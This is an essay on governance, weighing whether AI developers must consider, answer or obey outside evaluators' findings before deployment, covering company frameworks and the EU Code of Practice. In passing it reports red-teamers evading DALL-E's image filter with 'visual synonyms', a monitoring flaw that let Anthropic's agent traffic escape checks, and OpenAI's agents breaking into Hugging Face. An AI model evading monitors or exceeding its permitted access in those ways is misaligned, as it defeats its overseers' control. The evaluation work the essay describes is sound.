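# Should AI Developers Have to Weigh Outside Evidence Before Setting Deployment Conditions?

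## What outside evidence is and which decisions it can change

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and decide when and on what terms other people may use them. People outside those companies also learn about the models. Some are testers the company invited. Others run a business that relies on a model, find a flaw by accident, or suffer the consequences of one. What they learn is outside evidence, and it often bears on whether and how the company should release a model. At present, the company is mostly free to decide what to do with this evidence. The dispute is over whether it should be required to accept the evidence, consider it, reply to it, or in some cases do what the finder recommends.

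### Who can learn what

The developer is the company that trains a model and decides on its release (called the "provider" in the EU's AI Act). Its staff see the training data, the internal test results and the versions that are never released, so they know more about the model than anyone else. They mainly lack knowledge of places where they aren't present.

A deployer is an organisation that uses the model or builds it into its own product or service. A hospital that uses the model to draft discharge letters might notice that it leaves out the dose whenever a doctor has abbreviated the drug's name, which a general test would be unlikely to catch. The Partnership on AI accepts in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that businesses further down the supply chain "play a crucial role in anticipating deployment-specific risks".

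Red-teamers look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Some got past the ban on sexual images in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of harmless things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened its defences before release, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

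An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests models or reviews safety practices. Because it can run the same test on several companies' models, it can compare a new model with its competitors. It usually works remotely. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let it send the model questions over an API (a connection between computers), read the model's written-out reasoning, and see answers to a questionnaire.

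An embedded assessor does this work from inside the company, with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Anthropic in which METR found that changing one software setting made the company's systems misclassify traffic from its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). The monitors were then much less likely to check that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

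An affected person is anyone who bears a model's effects, whether or not they use it or have a contract with the developer. For example, a landlord might reject a tenant because an AI screening tool confused her with someone of the same name who owes a debt. She knows the debt isn't hers, but the landlord sees only a low score, and the developer doesn't know about the case.

These roles overlap. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. By October, Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation work, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

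### How a release decision runs

The developer's staff see the model first, so they decide which risks to worry about and run the first tests. Their early results also suggest where outsiders should look.

The value of an outside test depends a good deal on which version of the model the testers get. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the most dangerous users could do with the model, but that version isn't the one released, and later changes may make the results obsolete. The finished version is the one people will use, but if testers get it only after launch, the public already has it too. Ahmad and colleagues describe this trade-off for four stages of access. The time allowed for testing also matters. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14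 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, although 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard among evaluators. If a finding arrives four days before release, the developer can probably still add a filter but can hardly retrain the model without delaying the release.

After the tests, the developer judges the risk by comparing the results with its safety framework, its published policy on assessing severe risks and deciding whether to proceed. Outsiders can contribute at this stage by criticising the reasoning, without running tests of their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few outside groups have the computing infrastructure to run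 that experiment. So, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company showed outsiders its methods and results over several weeks, and their comments changed how it did the final retraining.

The developer then sets the deployment conditions, which specify who gets access, for which uses, with which safeguards and monitoring, and when the developer will narrow or withdraw that access. It releases the model, usually with a system card, which describes the tests, risks and safeguards. It then monitors use and complaints, and revises the conditions if something goes wrong. In practice, developers repeat these steps. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before the developer decides whether to release.

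Deployers and affected people mostly contribute evidence late in this sequence. The hospital can't find the missing doses until it has the model, and the tenant doesn't know there is a model. Their evidence can change the conditions when they are revised, but it will seldom shape the first set unless the developer seeks it.

### The conditions that evidence can change

| Condition | What the developer does | A finding that might lead to it |
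|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Releases the model to a small group first and widens later | Testers can't agree how it will behave with ordinary users |
| Vetted users | Opens a capability only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked | The model finds software flaws that would help attackers as much as defenders |
| Usage limits | Forbids or caps particular uses | A hospital finds that the model drops drug doses |
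| Added safeguards | Trains the model to refuse, or puts a filter around it | A red-teamer finds wording that gets past a ban |
| Monitoring | Watches for a particular pattern of use | An evaluator finds a misuse that filters catch only some of the time |
| Delay | Postpones the release | A serious failure turns up and nobody has a fix |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model or a feature away from users | Harm continues after release in spite of the safeguards |

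Added safeguards are the easiest of these to document. Red-teamers found that GPT-4o, a model that talks, sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI used the red-teamers' data to build defences that detect when the model drifts from its preset voice. Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on how it released the model. The Partnership on AI points out that once a developer has let people download a model, it can't shut down what they build with it. For a downloadable model, then, most of the evidence that will affect the developer's decisions has to arrive before release.

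The developer's leadership usually decides all of this, including whether to ask outsiders at all. According to the safety frameworks quoted by Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI uses it "when available and feasible". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by having signatories bring in independent evaluators. At some companies, an unresolved concern could also go to a body above or beside the executives, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A deployer can set tighter limits on its own product or stop using the model, but the affected person usually has no decision to make.

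### Five strengths of duty

Suppose a charity that runs a crisis line gets three weeks to test a new chatbot before launch. In 9 of 50 long conversations, the chatbot stops directing a suicidal user to help after about an hour. The charity writes to the developer and recommends keeping under-18s off the chatbot until the developer fixes the fault.

If a developer has only a duty to receive findings, it must provide a way to submit them and accept those that arrive. An automatic acknowledgement would be enough, even if nobody read the findings.

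A duty to consider requires someone with a say in the launch to read the report and take it into account before deciding, but it doesn't require them to tell the charity what they concluded. If the developer then releases the chatbot to everyone on schedule, neither the charity nor anyone else without access to the developer's records can tell whether that person considered the report carefully or not at all.

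Under a duty to answer, the developer must say whether it accepts the finding and what it has changed, with reasons. It might write that the charity tested an older version, and that when the developer's staff repeated the 50 conversations on the launch version, the fault came up once. The developer may still launch to teenagers, but the charity can dispute its answer, and any weak reason will be on record if a teenager is harmed.

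If the developer has a duty to act on the finding unless there is good reason not to, the default changes. It has to keep under-18s out unless it can justify letting them in. The repeat test might well justify that, but a rival's launch date would not. But someone has to judge what counts as a good reason, and if that is the developer, the duty amounts to little more than a duty to answer.

Under a duty to obey, the charity's report is binding and restricts release until the charity and the developer resolve it or a higher body overturns it. The developer can use the repeat test only to argue its case to that body. This protects teenagers from the first day if the charity was right, even if the developer disagrees, but if the 9 failures came from a mistake in the charity's test, the developer has to shut teenagers out for as long as the appeal takes.

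Most current practice seems to sit near the weak end, and it is largely voluntary. OpenAI describes outside assessments as "helping to inform" its decisions, which amounts to considering them. In the gpt-oss case it came closer to answering the reviewers, by recording which of their recommendations it had adopted and giving its reasons for leaving out the others. The requirement also need not be equally strong for every finding, since an anonymous complaint and a replicated result from a specialist laboratory could reasonably call for different treatment.

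### Two grounds for a duty

One reason to impose any of these duties is that developers would make better decisions. Outsiders try things that insiders don't think of, and they have less reason to hope for a clean result. OpenAI justifies outside assessment this way, as a protection against "blind spots" and "self-confirmation". This argument depends on how useful the evidence is, so it weakens if most reports repeat what the developer already knows, or if reading them takes staff away from more useful tests.

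The other reason is that a developer who exposes people to a risk owes them a hearing, whether or not they can tell it anything new. A court hears the accused even when the evidence looks overwhelming, partly out of respect for the person whose life the verdict will change. By the same reasoning, parents of teenagers who use the chatbot could claim a hearing even if the developer's own tests had already found the fault.

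One objection is that people, including every driver, impose risks on strangers all the time without consulting them. But drivers run the same risks they impose, under rules that voters can change, whereas a few companies set the conditions of release for everybody else. So the claim to a hearing looks strongest where the harm would be serious and the people exposed to it gain little from the model. The claim is also hard to put into practice, because a developer can't hear millions of people one at a time and someone would have to choose who speaks for them.

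Who gets heard depends partly on the reason for listening to outsiders. METR's tester at Anthropic bore no special risk from the monitoring flaw, and that finding deserves an answer because it was useful. The tenant may have little to teach the developer about its model but still have a good claim to be heard. The Partnership on AI gives people like the tenant lower priority. Its minimum practices for some models include a feedback channel for direct users, while seeking out people whom the model affects indirectly is optional. Anthropic says that it wants to be "publicly accountable" and that, because it can't publish everything, evaluators will report their evidence and conclusions in its place. That informs the public about the decision but doesn't give them a say in it.

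The reason for the duty also limits how strong it can be. A right to a hearing supports a duty to listen and give reasons, but not a veto, since giving every affected person a veto would stop every release. Anyone who wants outside findings to be binding has to argue that this would lead to better decisions, either because the outsider is more likely to be right than the developer or because a wrongful release is much worse than a wrongful delay.

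### From invited red-teamers to embedded assessors

OpenAI has used external red-teamers since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. For GPT-4 in 2023, it prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model might act on its own or seek power, and it let independent organisations test early versions. OpenAI invited these testers. People who tested without an invitation had less protection, and at a workshop in October 2024 many speakers called for "safe harbors", legal and technical protections for outside evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said there that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports. In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, acknowledged that red-teaming needs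 "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks".

For several years outsiders kept testing the model but saw little of the company. Charnock and colleagues date the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring. The next came after the break-in at Hugging Face, when staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what its agents had done, although they couldn't query the model involved.

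In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September, according to thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At the end of the month six companies signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. By then Anthropic had announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

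OpenAI named its own assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which are meant to catch behaviour such as deception. Critics told NPR that the access fell far short of Altman's promise (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, and thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that Transluce would then get information on how test results feed into OpenAI's decisions to release a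 model.

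## The view that developers should decide for themselves

An assessor working inside Anthropic learns more than one who sends questions from outside, but someone still has to decide what the findings mean for a release. On one view, the developer should decide. It would ask outsiders for evidence when it expects to learn something, give that evidence whatever weight it thinks right, and not have to explain its reasoning to anyone. People who hold this view can be keen on outside testing, but they object to a rule that makes a company commission tests it doesn't think it needs or defer to the results.

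### Why the developer might be the best judge

Suppose an outside tester reports that a new model can plan a break-in to a hospital's computer network. According to OpenAI (2026), some cyber evaluations deliberately use "lowered safeguards", so the tester may be right and the public may still be safe. The developer knows things the tester may not, including which filters the released model will have, how closely staff will watch for misuse, and whether a later version already fixes the fault. The argument for letting developers decide is much weaker when the evidence comes from somewhere they can't see, such as hospital wards where a model leaves out drug doses.

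The developer is also accountable for the result of a release. If it goes badly, customers, courts and regulators will turn to the company that made the model, and a company that had to follow an outsider's finding could blame the outsider. Testing can also cause problems. OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries of the tests. A company that may have to answer for such incidents has a reason to choose who tests its models and under what controls. But a developer answers for only part of the harm its model might cause. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, no AI company could compensate everyone who fell ill, so what the company stands to lose is a poor guide to how careful it should be.

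Another argument for leaving the decision to developers is speed. A developer that learns on a Friday evening of a trick that defeats its filters needs to change them that night, without first convening a panel. Formal procedures also take time from people who would otherwise be fixing problems. Charnock and colleagues, who favour embedded assessments, accept that hosting one may "slow or displace other work". The argument seems strongest for emergencies after release, when acting fast usually means tightening the conditions. A rule could allow for that by letting the developer restrict access first and explain later. The argument is weaker before a launch, when the developer has usually set the deadline itself.

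The last argument is that testers have some reason to warn too often. If a tester's false alarm delays a launch by a month, the developer loses a month's sales and users go without the product, while the tester loses very little. If the tester misses a real danger, its reputation suffers. The developer therefore has a reason to discount testers' warnings, since it loses sales when they delay a launch.

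Testers who want the developer to invite them back have the opposite incentive, though, and at least one developer seems to worry more about this incentive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) rules out reviewers who rely wholly on AI developers for their income and standing, because Anthropic wants reviewers to be candid "rather than focused on writing comments that Anthropic will approve of". The policy's selection criteria include nothing comparable to screen out alarmists.

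### Microsoft's case against a requirement

Microsoft made a detailed case for discretion while experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, is unsigned, but Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to Germany's economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists.

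Microsoft wanted a Code that "encourages, rather than requires" outside assessment. It argued that the AI Act obliges developers to evaluate their models but, in Recital 114, lets them choose internal or external testing. It also argued that "AI evaluation science and standards are nascent", that few outsiders are expert in the risks of the models themselves, and that there is no settled way to tell whether an external test is valid. In its view, a requirement would therefore use up "limited risk management resources without clear value towards regulatory outcomes". Microsoft also wanted less emphasis on giving outsiders access to a model's inner workings. It said developers could instead use bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) or let outsiders contribute to in-house tests.

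Under Microsoft's proposal, the Code would encourage outside assessment before release if the model posed risks that existing models didn't, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and the developer could find qualified assessors. The expertise condition is a problem because a company may not know what expertise it lacks, and even a company with plenty of expertise can miss things. Anthropic presumably understood its own monitoring system, yet METR's tester found flaws there that the company had missed.

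The shortage of assessors is a better argument, at least for the next few years. If every developer had to hire one tomorrow, some would hire people who couldn't do the job well. But the shortage might persist because so few developers have to hire assessors, and a requirement with a long lead time could help end it.

Twelve associations from Europe's digital sector shared the general complaint about burdens. They objected to the amount of reporting and called the same draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, wanted the Code to prescribe testing by qualified and independent third parties, according to its entry in the German register, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex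 für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025). Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, thought that the draft left the role of external evaluations unclear and that, because of the influence of large US companies, it risked merely legitimising those companies' existing practices.

Microsoft lost on its main point, since the final Code requires independent evaluators, with exceptions that include developers who search for a qualified one and can't find one. In 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, signalled general support for embedded assessments, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is compatible with the 2025 paper, because a company can welcome assessors and still not want a law that requires them.

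### What the companies' own policies promise

The safety frameworks of the large developers mostly follow this view. OpenAI commits to outside testing "when available and feasible", which depends on whether a suitable tester exists and the work is practical. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use "as appropriate", which also lets the company decide that a test isn't worth doing. OpenAI's wording is firmer on paper, but its commitment applies only once it has judged that a release warrants deeper testing, so it has the same choice at an earlier step.

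Anthropic's policy, now in version 3.4, is the most specific about what happens to outside evidence. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the measures against them. Its experts write a draft and collect comments from colleagues and "usually" from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then receive the draft with "any available external feedback" and "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it.

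They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, together with the report and the internal feedback. The policy doesn't list the external feedback among the things they must send. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a decision to proceed only if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

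A Risk Report must have a full outside review only if the Trust asks for one, as it has had the power to do since April 2026, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for an outside safety researcher to judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic decides whether a model meets this standard.

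If a review takes place, the reviewers get a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreements and recommendations. They can publish anything except confidential information. The Trust has to approve the choice of reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. These are real protections, and Anthropic says it wants the reviewers' judgments to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees. But the reviewers receive the report after the two executives have approved it, within a week of the board and the Trust. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier and may require that later. Anthropic doesn't promise in the policy to reply to the reviewers, and a model can launch between reviews because Risk Reports follow a calendar.

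Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. The group may ask for independent expert opinions, which it then considers. The company's leadership makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework covers "external expert input" among other subjects. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of the company's approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

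Elon Musk of xAI, like Nadella, has signalled support for embedded assessors in general terms. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left release approval to an internal governance body. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team could ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the model. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, company insiders make the decision, with outside results as one input. Where anyone can overrule the executives, it is the company's own board or, in some cases at Anthropic, a trust that the company set up.

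Anthropic's policy used to constrain the company more. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. An outsider who showed that the safeguards were inadequate could have cited that commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone, and with narrower commitments that depend on what competitors do. For example, it will still delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument for safety, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

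Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. This argument has little to do with who understands the models best. Even so, Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide which safety arguments are good enough. Its disagreement with people who want binding outside review is therefore largely about whether one company should accept it before the others do.

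### What governments have asked for

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves a large exception. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks. This second commitment requires only disclosure, so a company could meet it by stating that no outsiders take part. The commitments are voluntary, but they led companies to publish a good deal, and 12 companies had safety frameworks by the end of 2025.

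California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, wrote part of this view into law. It applies to large frontier developers, broadly companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using the most computing power. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to hire an evaluator, and those that do can reject the findings.

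SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That gives lawyers a good reason to keep the promises vague. It is much harder to violate a promise to test models "as appropriate" than one that says "we will have two independent laboratories test every model." The risk of penalties may also help explain why some companies now keep two documents. OpenAI has a separate governance framework, and Anthropic meets SB 53's requirements in compliance frameworks distinct from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The commitments the state could enforce are therefore in the less well-known document.

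*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested from academic experts, came out a few months before SB 53. It recommended a policy of "trust but verify", which would draw on the industry's expertise and establish "robust mechanisms to independently verify safety claims". SB 53 goes some way towards the first half. Companies must describe any verification they arrange, but they don't have to arrange any. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by also requiring large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, as Charnock and colleagues note. The auditor would check that a company had done what its framework promised, which leaves little to check if the framework is full of qualifiers, and would not judge whether the company was right to dismiss a particular warning.

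Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, so a signatory that dropped its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no penalty. Agreeing to have an auditor is also not the same as agreeing to act on the auditor's findings.

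### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published the most systematic attempt to measure these promises, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

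Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low marks don't just reflect an impossible standard. The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Governance, median company | 20% |
| Governance, if one company had adopted every best practice | 75% |
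| Having an executive in charge of risk, median company | 0% |
| Having an executive in charge of risk, Anthropic | 75% |
| Companies scoring 0% on internal audit | 7 of 12 |

Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about significant actions such as pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it.

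The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. The criteria follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also worked on the study, and they assume that independent oversight is good. Someone who thinks developers are the best judges could reasonably reject that assumption. The finding about wording is harder to reject because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

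Several of the scores are out of date. Anthropic earned its 34% with version 2.2 of its policy, which it rewrote in February 2026 and revised four more times by July. The new provisions on outside review would probably raise its governance score, while dropping the commitment to pause would lower its score elsewhere. OpenAI's governance framework and the current edition of Google DeepMind's framework also appeared after the study.

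### Telling judgement from neglect

Suppose two companies receive the same warning that a model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. At one, three biologists spend a week repeating the test and find that the filters on the public version catch the problem. At the other, nobody reads the warning. Both companies launch on schedule, and both can truthfully claim to consider outside evidence "as appropriate". The main objection to leaving everything to the developer is that nobody outside can tell which company was careful. This objection applies even if most developers judge well, because the public still can't identify the ones that don't.

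The problem grows as the tests become less decisive. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it had to rely on assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, on AI that could take over AI research. An outsider can compare a plain pass or fail with the decision, but if the result depends on somebody's judgement, the outsider needs to know how that person made it.

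A defender of discretion might reply that a company that ignores warnings will eventually be found out, because it will have more accidents and lose customers. That is plausible for everyday faults, such as a chatbot that gives wrong refunds, but much less so for rare disasters. A company could ignore warnings about biological weapons for years without incident, and the first accident might be irreversible.

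A better reply is that people inside the company can review its decisions even if the public doesn't. Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. There is also some evidence that it will admit mistakes. In October 2024 it disclosed two lapses that an outsider would have struggled to discover: it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do.

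This reply has some force, but it depends on evidence reaching the people who could object. An employee who reads a Risk Report can't complain about a warning that the report leaves out. Anthropic also judged for itself that its lapses had posed minimal risk. It commissions an outside check of its procedures about once a year, but the check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that executives had received a warning without asking whether they had a good reason to dismiss it. These are also only one company's arrangements, and most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined contained nothing on internal audit.

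Developers can also argue that publishing their reasons would be dangerous. To explain why a warning about a virus doesn't matter, a company might have to describe the filter that stops the model from helping, and that description could help an attacker get around it. This is a good reason not to publish everything, but a company could still give its reasons in confidence to a board, a regulator or an outside reviewer. Anthropic already plans to show its reviewers almost everything.

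The developer's knowledge of its model and its need to act quickly are reasons to let it make the decision, but they don't excuse it from recording why. After a week's work, the first company's biologists would need only an hour to write a dated page stating what the warning was, who examined it and what they concluded. The second company couldn't honestly write one. A company's lawyers might still advise against keeping such a record, because showing that staff knew of a danger and went ahead could help someone who later sued. Charnock and colleagues report a similar fear about embedded assessors, whose findings could create legal risks for the company that hosts them. The possibility that a record would reveal such a decision is also a reason for everyone outside the company to want one.

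## The view that developers should answer findings with published reasons

People who hold the middle position in this dispute want the developer to publish what it did with each serious finding, and why. The developer can still reject a finding, or launch on schedule over an evaluator's objections, as long as it explains its decision. A dated internal record might let a judge or a board member work out years later whether anybody took a warning seriously, but it doesn't tell the person who sent the warning whether anyone opened it.

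This view limits the duty to answer to findings above some threshold. Two documents come close to it. The EU's Code of Practice has developers report their reasons to a regulator, and in September 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a way for developers to respond publicly to embedded assessors.

### What a published reason adds

Requiring developers to publish their reasons does some good before anyone reads them. A manager who has to write down why she thinks a warning is exaggerated may discover that she was relying on a filter nobody has tested against the reported method. Whoever reported the problem can then check her reasons. If a crisis-line charity reports a flaw in a chatbot and the developer wrongly replies that the charity tested an old version, the charity may be the only party able to spot the mistake.

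Publishing reasons could also make decisions worse. People who write for the public tend to write defensively, and a company that has publicly called a finding wrong may be embarrassed to change its mind. Vague answers would bring most of that harm and little of the benefit, so the value of requiring published reasons depends heavily on how specific they have to be.

The fairness argument supports published reasons more strongly than a hearing, because one document can reach everyone at risk and nobody has to choose who speaks for them. A published explanation lets a parent keep a child off the chatbot, complain to a legislator, or see that the developer has dealt with the fault, though it doesn't make the child safer by itself.

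Who should be able to read the developer's reply depends on whether the aim is better decisions or fairness. For better decisions, a frank reply to the evaluator and a competent regulator might work as well as a public one, and possibly better, since the developer would have less reason to be guarded. Fairness requires a reply that the people at risk can read. Someone who cares only about better decisions could therefore be reasonably satisfied with the EU's Code, but someone who cares about fairness will think it doesn't go far enough.

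### From framework to decision under the EU's Code

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what a developer must do before and after it releases a model with "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. Every signatory must examine four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; humans losing control of a model; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or of discrimination, but one tenant's mistaken rejection would probably not count as systemic.

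The sequence starts with the safety framework. Under Measure 1.1(2)(d), the developer describes "whether and, if so, by what process" input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decision to go ahead with a model. This measure excludes the results of independent evaluations because other provisions cover them. A developer could truthfully write that outsiders have no influence. But if it describes a process, it has to follow that process, because Measure 1.2 commits it to carrying out its framework. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, gets an unredacted copy of the framework.

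For testing, Appendix 3.5 requires the developer to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to its own testers. "Independent" rules out anyone who depends on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. The evaluators must get adequate access and time, and the drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most tests.

One of the two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which either predates the chapter or has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no difference between the two models that would materially raise the risk. This exemption is sensible for a smaller version of a model already on sale.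 But the developer makes the comparison itself, and a difference it overlooks won't count against the exemption.

The other exemption applies if the developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint one. It must then treat the missing tests as a source of extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, which, at least on paper, makes release harder to justify.

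The developer then uses the results to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to define measurable tiers of capability in advance, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For cyberattacks, one tier might be explaining known software flaws and the next might be finding and exploiting new ones unaided. The developer must justify these tiers and leave a safety margin, since tests can understate what a model can do and users can defeat safeguards. It must also consider the outside evaluations, because Measure 4.1 requires it to take into account everything it gathered while analysing the risk.

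Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. An evaluator can't stop the release by reporting that the risk is unacceptable, because the developer is bound only by its own conclusion.

Developers give their reasons in a Model Report to the AI Office. Measure 7.2 of the Code requires them to justify in detail why they consider the risk acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how they made the decision. They state "whether" outside input informed the decision and, for input from independent evaluators, "whether and how" it did. A yes or no would therefore be enough for a warning from a patients' group, but an evaluator's result requires some explanation, which is the closest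 the Code comes to a duty to answer.

Measure 7.4 makes the explanation easier to check. The developer attaches any available reports from its evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It doesn't have to endorse the reports, and the evaluators still decide whether to publish them. The developer also explains why it chose those evaluators or, if it used none, which exemption applied. An official can then compare the evaluator's account with the developer's and see what the developer left out.

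Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report after launch if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the report's justification. A serious incident could do that, as could a near miss with a similar model or a better way of testing. Evidence that comes from deployers and the public through the monitoring and incident reporting in Measures 3.5 and 9.1 can also trigger an update. If the developer makes a significant change to the model, it must finish the update before the change goes on the market. Its most capable models generally need a new report every six months even if nothing has gone wrong.

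The timing rules show that the drafters thought the reasons for proceeding were the most urgent part of the report. The full report is due by the time the model goes on sale, but a developer acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay, which must contain those reasons.

### What the Code leaves open

A developer that receives seven findings from an evaluator could write only that the results led it to strengthen its filters, which would be true even if it acted on two findings and ignored five. The AI Office might not accept this as an account of "how" the evaluator informed the decision, and it can request records of key decisions. But the Code doesn't require the developer to reply to each finding, or to reply to the evaluator at all.

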